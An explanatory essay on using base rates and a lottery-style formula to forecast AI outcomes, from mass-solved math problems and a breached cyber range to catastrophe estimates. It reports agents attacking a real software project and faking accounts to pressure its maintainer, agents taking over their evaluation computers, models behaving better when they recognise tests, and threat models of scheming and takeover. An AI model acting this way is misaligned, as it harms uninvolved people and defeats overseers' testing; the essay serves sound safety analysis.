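The forecaster should also write down r, a and s separately before the results arrive. A forecast can be right because an estimate of r that was too high cancelled an estimate of s that was too low, and such a forecast will fail when conditions change. The second sensor's records help because they include false readings that the airport rejected. Counting these failed attempts along with the successful ones gives a better estimate of r than counting the successful ones alone, and the proportion of all attempts that got through gives an estimate of s.

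Someone has to judge whether each surprising reading was genuine, preferably without knowing what the forecaster predicted. Nearby stations and humidity readings can help, as they did in Paris. If the forecasts are public, the forecaster can withhold a random half of them and compare the outcomes with those of the published half. A difference too large to be luck would mean that publishing the forecasts had changed the outcomes.

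## Do AI systems reach outcomes that chance would almost never produce?

Mathematics is a good place to test forecasts based on past frequencies because it has hundreds of well-known open problems, some more than a century old, and it is usually clear when somebody has solved one. In 2026, one base rate in mathematics stopped giving accurate forecasts.

### A record number of solved problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) measures progress on famous math problems by ranking them by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025.

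A forecaster who wanted a base rate in June could have used AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which followed conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that they had a half-life of about 100 years. On that estimate, half of the notable conjectures open today will still be open a century from now. The chance that a given one falls within six months is

1 − 2^(−0.5/100) ≈ 0.35 per cent

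so the expected number of solutions among 100 problems is about a third of one. This is roughly two every three years, which is compatible with the record from 1992 to 2025. If the problems fall independently, the chance of 32 or more solutions in six months is less than 1 in 10^50.

AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort its estimate, but a more accurate history would not have helped a forecaster much. Even a forecaster who expected every year to match the record would have predicted two solutions in six months and put the chance of 32 at less than 1 in 10^26.

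The forecast fails because it assumes that problems are solved at a constant rate and independently of one another. Those assumptions were reasonable while a few specialists worked on each problem for years. By 2026, a single AI model could attempt thousands of problems within weeks, so one improvement to the model made each of them more likely to be solved. The record of past solutions was a poor guide to this change, just as temperature records from before the betting were a poor guide to tampering with the Paris thermometer.

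On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, and puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

Blind search cannot explain these results. Leech and colleagues estimate that each took between 1 million and 20 million tokens (words or parts of words). Someone who pressed keys at random 20 million times on a 50-symbol keyboard would type a given string of four symbols about three times on average, and would probably never type a given string of five, but one of the proofs is 62 pages long. Trying many candidates can turn up a counterexample, but only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made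 up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The model still failed on most of the problems. It fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 per cent, so it fully solved about 6 per cent of the 4,000. If those problems had the half-life that AI Impacts found, each had about a 1 in 1,700 chance of being solved in a given month, and the model made a solution about a hundred times as likely. It was still unlikely to solve any particular problem on the list. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve. Without that data, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem it was likely to solve.

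The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is better evidence than a list of successes because people had named it in advance. A list could consist of famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, called it the result that people had most often named as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He added that a week earlier, forecasters still expected the proof in 2035. That was already much earlier than the base rate suggested, which implied an even chance of a proof by 2126.

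In all these cases, people set the goal. OpenAI mostly used a single prompt for each problem. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open". In the lottery formula, OpenAI fixed r and a at one, and the results measure s, the probability of success. The model chose how to approach each proof, but its results don't show that it would have taken up mathematics without being asked.

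Human guidance played a larger part in the Riemann proof. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right setting for the full problem. He says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore evidence of what a mathematician and an AI system can achieve together, and someone forecasting when the hypothesis would be proved did not need to separate their contributions.

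### A network built to resist attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would be able to break into the network's most protected systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

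GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut its twelfth short, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions were below 78 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding every time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were good evidence about that model but a poor predictor of how its successors would perform.

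Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards. The simulated computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also smaller and simpler than most real ones. A setup error started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, but they started without login credentials and had no internet access.

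Because of these conditions, the result doesn't show how often an attack would succeed against a real company. An attacker would also have to get into the network and evade a security team that might remove them. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

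Even a small share of vulnerable networks could matter, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost only $168. If one network in 100 were open to such an attack, an attacker who chose targets at random would need 100 attempts on average to find one, which would cost about $17,000. Haigh expects openly available models to reach similar abilities during 2027, which would let more people try.

As in mathematics, people had set the goal. AISI told the models what to achieve but not how, and had not planted a route for them to find. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. This is strong evidence that they can steer towards a difficult target, but it doesn't show how often they would attack a network without being asked.

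### Accidents among billions of runs

An AI system may also do serious harm accidentally. Language models generate text one token at a time, choosing each partly at random, so the same request can produce different results. Very occasionally, an unlucky series of choices might lead an agent (here, a model that can act on a computer) to delete a company's database.

Repetition can make this accident likely even though no one aims at it. If it happens once in a billion runs, and a billion people each run the agent once a day, it will happen about 365 times a year, with a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once on any given day.

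A developer who wants to measure such a rate directly needs a billion runs on average to see a single failure. Estimating it to within about 10 per cent would take around 100 failures, and therefore 100 billion runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use a much cheaper method called importance sampling. They alter the model so that it fails far more often, then correct for the alteration by giving each failure a weight:

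weight = probability of the output in the original model / its probability in the altered model

The average weight per run, counting runs without a failure as zero, is an estimate of the original failure rate.

For example, suppose a model deletes the database through a wrong command in 2 of every 10 billion runs and through a faulty script in 8 of every 10 billion, or one in a billion overall. An ideal altered model would make both failures 100 million times more common, at 2 per cent and 8 per cent. In 1,000 runs, it would fail about 100 times. Each failure would have a weight of 1 in 100 million, and averaging these weights over all 1,000 runs gives the correct total of one in a billion.

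It is hard to make every way of failing more common by a similar factor. Suppose instead that the altered model uses the wrong command in 10 per cent of runs but the faulty script in only one in a million. A test of 1,000 runs will then almost certainly miss the script and give an estimate of 2 in 10 billion, a fifth of the true value. In about one in 1,000 such tests, the script will appear, and its large weight will make the estimate about 800 times the true value.

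Yang and colleagues adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. They need a score that shows whether an adjustment brings the model closer to failing, even before it has failed. Training on that score alone would teach the model one easy way to fail and neglect the others. They therefore add a penalty for departing from the original model's choices, and vary its strength during training according to how unevenly the failures are weighted.

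They tested the method on more than 300 rare events whose probabilities they had estimated independently. For the appearance of particular tokens with a probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. On the smaller of two models, estimates from 128 runs each fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability 95 per cent of the time, averaged over the events rarer than 1 in 10 million.

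An estimate for a one-in-a-billion failure could then be anywhere from 1 in 63 million to 1 in 16 billion. A developer could distinguish that failure from a one-in-a-million failure, but wouldn't know whether to expect one accident in a billion runs or ten. The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates required so many runs. Someone also has to define the failure beforehand, so the method can't estimate the rate of an accident that nobody has thought of.

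### Failures that serve a goal

Some harmful conduct recurs because it helps a system achieve something. Such conduct may be as rare overall as an accident, but its rate can rise much faster when circumstances change.

Suppose two AI systems each misbehave in one task in a million. The first makes random slips. The second cuts a corner whenever this would help it finish and nobody is checking, an opportunity that arises in one task in a million. If a company then uses both for work where that opportunity arises in one task in 100, the first system still misbehaves in one task in a million, but the second now does so in one in 100, 10,000 times as often as before.

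Intent also calls for different precautions. A second copy of the system that must approve every action will catch most random slips. Like the reactor's second pump, it gives less protection against intent, because two copies with the same goal of finishing the task may both approve the shortcut. Importance sampling also helps less, because the method of Yang and colleagues holds the prompt fixed. A prompt that offers no shortcut reveals little about this conduct, and with the right prompt, ordinary sampling would find it quickly.

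In an incident at AISI in July 2026, AI agents' behaviour looks more like the pursuit of a goal than a random slip. AISI had given several models a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and some safety filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

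This conduct occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, so it was not rare in that test, though it may be rare elsewhere. Random errors would hardly ever produce a series of actions that supported one another like this. A misunderstanding is a more plausible explanation, since the model might have believed that the project and its maintainer were part of the exercise.

In an October 2026 study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI replayed the scenario to test whether ignorance explained the attack. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. Ignorance is therefore a weak explanation, although a model that suspects a test may not believe what it is told about the target.

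The replays are only partial evidence of a goal, because they change the victim but not whether the attack would help solve the challenge. Making the attack useless for the challenge would be a more direct use of Kenton and colleagues' test for agents. If the model then stopped attacking, that would suggest it had been attacking for a purpose. If it continued, another explanation would be more likely, such as a habit learned in training.

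The test's design explains part of what happened. AISI says in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it provided internet access to give the agents the tools a real attacker would have. It has since tightened that access, started monitoring its tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. A model with neither internet access nor an offensive task has far less opportunity to behave this way. But no such action occurred in 112 runs of the same challenge, so the design did not make this behavior inevitable.

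Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), also notes the internet access and the disabled safeguards. It still calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which puts part of the responsibility on the model. AISI had chosen the goal of solving the challenge, but nobody had asked the model to deceive a stranger. The incident is therefore better evidence that a system may choose harmful means for itself than the mathematical proofs or the simulated network are. It doesn't show that the model had a long-term aim of its own.

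In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often stated that they were being tested. Their behavior may have improved in general, or they may behave better when they notice a test. Comparing the replays in which a model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't could help distinguish these explanations, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

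### What 3,000 clean tests can rule out

Developers would like to infer from a clean test record that a system is safe. The usual calculation is the rule of three, the 95 per cent limit of about 3/n used above for lottery fraud and thermometer tampering. If a system fails in a fraction f of tasks, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing n tests without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

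(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

For 3,000 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A system that handles a million tasks a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day at that rate. Showing by this method that failures are rarer than one in a billion would take about three billion clean tests.

The rule also applies to real use only if the tests resemble it. If only one test task in a million gives the corner-cutter its opportunity, 3,000 tests have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a task. The rule correctly limits the average failure rate for that mixture of tasks, but not the rate for a company whose work provides the opportunity in one task in 100.

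Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Suppose a system never fails when it recognises a test, and otherwise fails in 1 task in 100. The table shows its chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

| Share of tests it recognises | Tests it takes for real use | Chance of a clean record |
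|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 1 in 12 trillion |
| 90 per cent | 300 | 5 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 30 | 74 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 3 | 97 per cent |
| All | 0 | 100 per cent |

A system that recognises 99 per cent of the tests will probably pass them all. The developer would then conclude that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, when it fails ten times that often in real use. Only the 30 tests that it mistook for real use are evidence of how it behaves there, and by the rule of three, passing 30 tests can only put the failure rate below about 10 per cent.

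More tests help if the system fails to recognise some of them as tests. With 30,000 tests, it would mistake 300 for real use, and its chance of a clean record would fall to 5 per cent. If it recognises every test, a clean record is certain whether the system is safe or fails in every real task. The likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is then one, so the developer learns nothing about which is true, however many tests it runs.

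Test results can also make a system look more dangerous than it is in use. AISI's may have done so, because AISI removed safeguards and provided unusual opportunities. A developer can avoid both errors by sampling real use. If reviewers pick 3,000 real tasks at random and find no failures, the rule of three applies, provided that they can recognise a failure and the system can't detect which tasks they will review. But by then people are already relying on the system. A system that handles a million tasks a day and fails in 1 task in 100 will fail about 10,000 times on its first day.

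## Does the argument make a catastrophe caused by AI likely?

A system that fails 10,000 times in a day may still do no lasting harm. A catastrophe, here meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, would probably take many harmful steps that build on one another. Unrelated errors are unlikely to do that, but an agent could deliberately choose steps that do.

The case for worrying about such an agent has three premises:

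1. AI may be extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe by accident.
2. A capable AI system that aimed at a catastrophe, or at something that required one, could make it far more probable than accident would.
3. No such system existed in the past, so history is almost no evidence of how often one would try or succeed.

If these are true, the historical rate of catastrophes sets no upper limit on the future rate. In the lottery formula, history is a guide to p, but the risk from agents is r·s·a. Suppose someone thinks that p is one in a million for this century. If they also give r, s and a values of 1 in 100 each, the product adds another one in a million. They can rely on the historical figure only if they are confident that the product is much smaller. But the total is still only two in a million, so the argument removes a reason for confidence that a catastrophe is unlikely without showing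 that one is likely.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. Insurers already have to go beyond experience. For example, a US terrorism insurance programme asks them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, which has never happened. They can at least look up which buildings they insure, but for AI, each of the three factors needs its own evidence.

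### Will AI systems act on goals nobody gave them?

For this catastrophe, r is the probability that a highly capable AI system pursues a goal its developers did not intend and has enough freedom to act on it. It does not include the additional risk that people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with an engineered pathogen.

AI systems can do far more work unsupervised than they could a year ago. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) describes a test by the Center for AI Safety that uses freelance jobs of about ten hours each. AI systems did fewer than 2 per cent of these jobs acceptably a year ago and now do about 40 per cent. As companies give AI systems more of this work, a system with an unintended goal will have more opportunities to act on it.

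Developers have weak control over those goals, according to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots from human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. "We are not very good at directing the AI systems we create," he says in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. His reasons, summarised in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), are that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and that developers cannot yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

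In Christiano's main example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the platform Hugging Face and took over the computers running their evaluation. He thinks the incident went almost the way an attempted takeover of the world would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely. The incident, like AISI's in July, is good evidence that AI systems sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for. It is much weaker evidence about a, because a better test score doesn't require a catastrophe.

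The value of r also depends on how many developers there are and how similar their methods are. If ten developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of building such a system, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. If they all use the same training method, which either produces such systems or doesn't, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

### Would their goals require a catastrophe?

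Almost no developer would try to build a system that wants a catastrophe, so a depends mostly on whether other goals would lead to one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many would, because some things help with almost any goal, including staying in existence, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. A system that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would benefit from more computers, and people might get in its way. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom took this as a reason to think that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine.

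*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a theorem that supports part of Bostrom's case and illustrates it with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die immediately, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two of them and survival in the other four.

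The theorem applies to any decision-making process with settings that someone can change, such as the values it gives to outcomes. Suppose that for every setting that leads to outcomes in set A, there are n ways to rearrange it that lead to set B instead, and that these rearrangements are all different. Then, among the rearrangements of any setting,

number that favour B ≥ n × number that favour A

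In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. The theorem also covers processes that don't always choose the best outcome, such as some programs that learn by trial and error.

Turner and Tadepalli call such processes retargetable, much as Flint did in defining agents, and they expect better training methods to be more retargetable. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning method called DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing its rewards can't send it anywhere else. A method that can explore the whole level will go to different places for different rewards. Most of the possible rewards lie outside the first room, so most reward settings make it leave.

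The theorem counts settings without weighting them by how likely developers are to choose each one. Developers choose rewards deliberately, and Turner and Tadepalli say their result is no cause for concern if the system shares human interests. Keeping one's options open is also usually harmless, as when Pac-Man avoids a ghost.

Gallow examines Bostrom's thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much effort and probably fail. Power might likewise be useful to Sia without being worth pursuing.

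Gallow proves that in a single choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either. With more options, or a series of choices, he finds three biases:

- Sia somewhat prefers actions with more predictable results. In one of his examples, the probabilities of choosing three actions are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
- Sia tends to keep its desires. Suppose that keeping them allows a choice between two results, while changing them leads to one. If each of the three is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it keeps its desires two times in three.
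- Sia tends to keep its options open. If it can take the first of ten prizes or wait for the other nine, and each is equally likely to be its favourite, it waits 90 per cent of the time.

These biases don't amount to a drive for survival or resources. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The bias towards having more choices favours roulette. Gallow also warns repeatedly that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". If he has to pick a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he will probably pick neither.

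His results are not entirely reassuring. He also proves that an agent with random desires, making a single choice among n actions, has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of choosing any given action. If Sia had only three options and one was to take over the world, the chance that it would choose that one would be at least 1 in 4. With 20 options, the minimum falls to about 1 in 500,000. And Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument. He thinks it reasonable to suspect that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might want.

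*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds more truth in Bostrom's thesis. Tarsney defines power as the range of outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If that option widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will take some risk to get it.

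Real options are seldom so easy to compare. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The boost lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| | Chance of a good outcome with the veto | Chance of a good outcome with the boost |
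|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes only one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, while one that is hard to please prefers the boost. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

His argument predicts more if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Seeking such power would be attractive for nearly every goal, unless the attempt meant giving up a lot or the agent's prospects were already good. The argument predicts much less in a world of strong rivals, where no agent has much chance of such power. The values of a and s are connected, because a better chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile for more goals.

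One agent's power doesn't have to come at others' expense. If several friends would each go along with anyone else's choice of pizza, each of them has complete power over the order. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

### Can we learn anything by counting goals?

*Counting arguments in AI safety* describes a common argument for a high value of *a*. If there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, one should expect an X. Goals compatible with human survival may be a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so without a good reason to expect one of them, one should expect a dangerous goal.

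Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, used an argument of this kind in a report on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share people's aims to gain power later. The argument is that many different goals could give a system a reason to scheme, whereas a system that doesn't scheme must have benign motives. Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the number of possible goals is irrelevant unless training is equally likely to produce any of them. They point out that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, which often doesn't happen.

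Critics of counting arguments are right that a count alone proves little. Ten books can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, only one of them alphabetical, but librarians usually keep their books in that one. Turner, who co-wrote the theorem on retargetable decision-makers, has also criticised counting arguments about deceptive AI. He believes the field of AI alignment is partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas".

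Carlsmith relied mainly on a looser version of the argument, which doesn't treat all goals as equally likely. He reasoned that many goals would lead to scheming, and he saw no strong reason for training to avoid them all. This version is harder to dismiss, because training rewards behaviour that scores well, and a schemer might score as well as an honest system. If it did, scores alone would not lead training to favour honesty. Some other feature of training might, but we can't assume so. The failure of simple counting arguments therefore removes one reason to think *a* is high, but doesn't show that *a* is low.

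### Could an AI system succeed?

In 2025, the American research organisation RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. With an engineer and a mathematician, he tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an attempt by AI to cause extinction could succeed, not whether AI would make one.

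| Method | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to hit everyone or irradiate all farmland |
| Engineered diseases | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Heating the planet | Not with carbon dioxide, but possibly with much stronger gases | Someone would have to make a few hundred megatons of them without being stopped |

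Extinction is difficult to cause because a few thousand survivors might be enough to restore the species. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's eight billion people would leave about 800,000 alive. It would have to kill 99.99995 per cent to leave only 4,000.

The team concluded that an AI system would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep operating without human support. The objective is part of r and a, and the other three are part of s. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which supports the first premise. But he also thinks someone might build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

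The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises RAND as concluding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. The scenarios suggest that s is above zero, but they don't give it a value. The team examined only three threats, so an AI system might have methods they did not consider.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI system could take control first and kill people later. It would then have no reason to hurry, and it could order some people to kill others. If this is right, the obstacles RAND found matter less than whether people could stop a takeover, which would be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

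That depends heavily on how capable AI systems become. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have needed to be much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. Newer models have since broken into AISI's hardened network. Christiano thinks there is a "real chance" that within six to 18 months, people would find it very hard to defeat AI systems that openly fought them. He is describing s for systems that want to fight, so a could still be low.

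### Two illustrative estimates

Two people who accept all three premises can still reach very different conclusions. The values below are invented.

| | r | a | s | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.3 per cent |
| Higher estimate | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 16 per cent |

The higher estimate is 54 times the lower one. The difference in r accounts for a factor of 1.8, the difference in s for 2, and the difference in a for 15. If the two people agreed that a was 0.3, the lower estimate would rise to 4.5 per cent. In this example, they would learn most by studying what goals AI systems are likely to have.

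Both estimates are thousands of times higher than one in a million, but neither makes a catastrophe likely. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe by this route is more likely than not must put r, s and a each above one half. Putting a above one half means believing that a capable system with an unintended goal would probably aim at a catastrophe or at something that required one.

### Does multiplying stages make the answer too low?

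In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns against estimates of this form. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee and put his chances at 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination. Multiplying six probabilities that average about 52 per cent is enough to produce a 2 per cent estimate.

Yudkowsky's main complaint, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk 2016), is that each stage's probability must assume that all the earlier stages have happened. Silver probably did not imagine how much his opinion of Trump would have changed by the later stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who have learned to distrust overconfidence avoid high probabilities even when they are correct. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75 per cent chance of the nomination,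 which implies about 80 per cent for winning enough delegates and 90 per cent for then surviving the convention. Someone who refuses to go above 80 per cent for any stage can't give more than 11 per cent to an outcome that requires ten stages, however likely it is.

The same mistake could make an estimate of AI risk too low. Suppose AI systems are either easy or hard to control, with equal probability, and that r, a and s are all 0.1 if they are easy to control and all 0.9 if they are hard. Each factor averages 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5 per cent. But the correct probability is the average of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, which is 36.5 per cent.

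This is a good objection to careless multiplication, but not to the formula, because a and s already describe an agent that intervenes. Someone who sets a at 0.02 should therefore ask whether they would still believe that figure after a highly capable system had started pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Trump's victory also does not prove that Silver's method was bad, since events with a 2 per cent chance happen one time in 50.

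*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which is overestimating the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If there are ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and each has a 1 per cent chance, the total is about 10 per cent. Someone who gives each a 5 per cent chance, which may still sound modest, gets about 40 per cent. Their total will also be too high if they treat the ten ways as independent when all of them depend on the same condition.

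### What experts and forecasters estimate

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, reports that 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, took part. According to Longterm Wiki, experts put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6 per cent and superforecasters put it at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds despite incentives to persuade one another.

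The estimates for AI alone ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. The form of a question can also change the estimates greatly. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025) describes a survey in which the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X". People whose answers depend this much on the form of the question probably don't have a settled estimate.

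More recent figures are also hard to compare, because they concern different events. In his 2025 article about the RAND study, Vermeer wrote that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause. A commenter on the survey warned of selection effects, since people who doubt these risks are unlikely to attend such a summit.

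Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts, although in 2022 they had been much less worried about extinction. Expecting serious harm from AI is consistent with thinking extinction very unlikely.

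Christiano has given some of the most alarming recent estimates. In September 2026, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae. In November, he told an audience in Toronto that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US army.

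He said that if the industry built AI as fast as possible, the chance of a takeover would be about 50 per cent. He expects slower development, so his overall estimate is much lower, though still exceptionally high. For example, if there were a 20 per cent chance of development at full speed, and the risk were otherwise 10 per cent, the total risk would be 18 per cent.

Christiano says that he has no mathematical model and that any figure expresses a subjective opinion. He is alarmed partly because of AI's progress in mathematics in October. Over two months, his estimate of the probability that AI progress will keep accelerating rose from one half to about two thirds. Faster progress is a good reason to raise s, and perhaps r if developers have less time for safety work. It is much weaker evidence about the goals AI systems will have.

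### Would the argument make any imaginable event likely?

Gallow imagines that Sia might want to put the Nike logo on the face of the Moon. We can't use history to put a useful upper limit on that risk either, since nobody has ever been able to do it. If the argument showed that a catastrophe was likely, it would seem to show that the logo was likely too, as was any other strange project a powerful agent could carry out.

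The argument can't show that all of these events are likely, because the values of a for mutually exclusive targets can't add up to more than one. If an agent is equally likely to pursue any of a million such projects, a is one in a million for each. The value of a could be higher for a catastrophe, because agents with many different goals might all cause one while pursuing those goals. If half of the million projects required taking control from people, a would be 0.5 for a takeover but still one in a million for the logo.

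The objection therefore depends on whether most goals make power worth pursuing. If they do, as Bostrom argues, a catastrophe is a much more probable target than the logo. If Gallow is right that his three biases give little reason to expect this, a high value of a needs other support, such as evidence about the goals that training gives systems.

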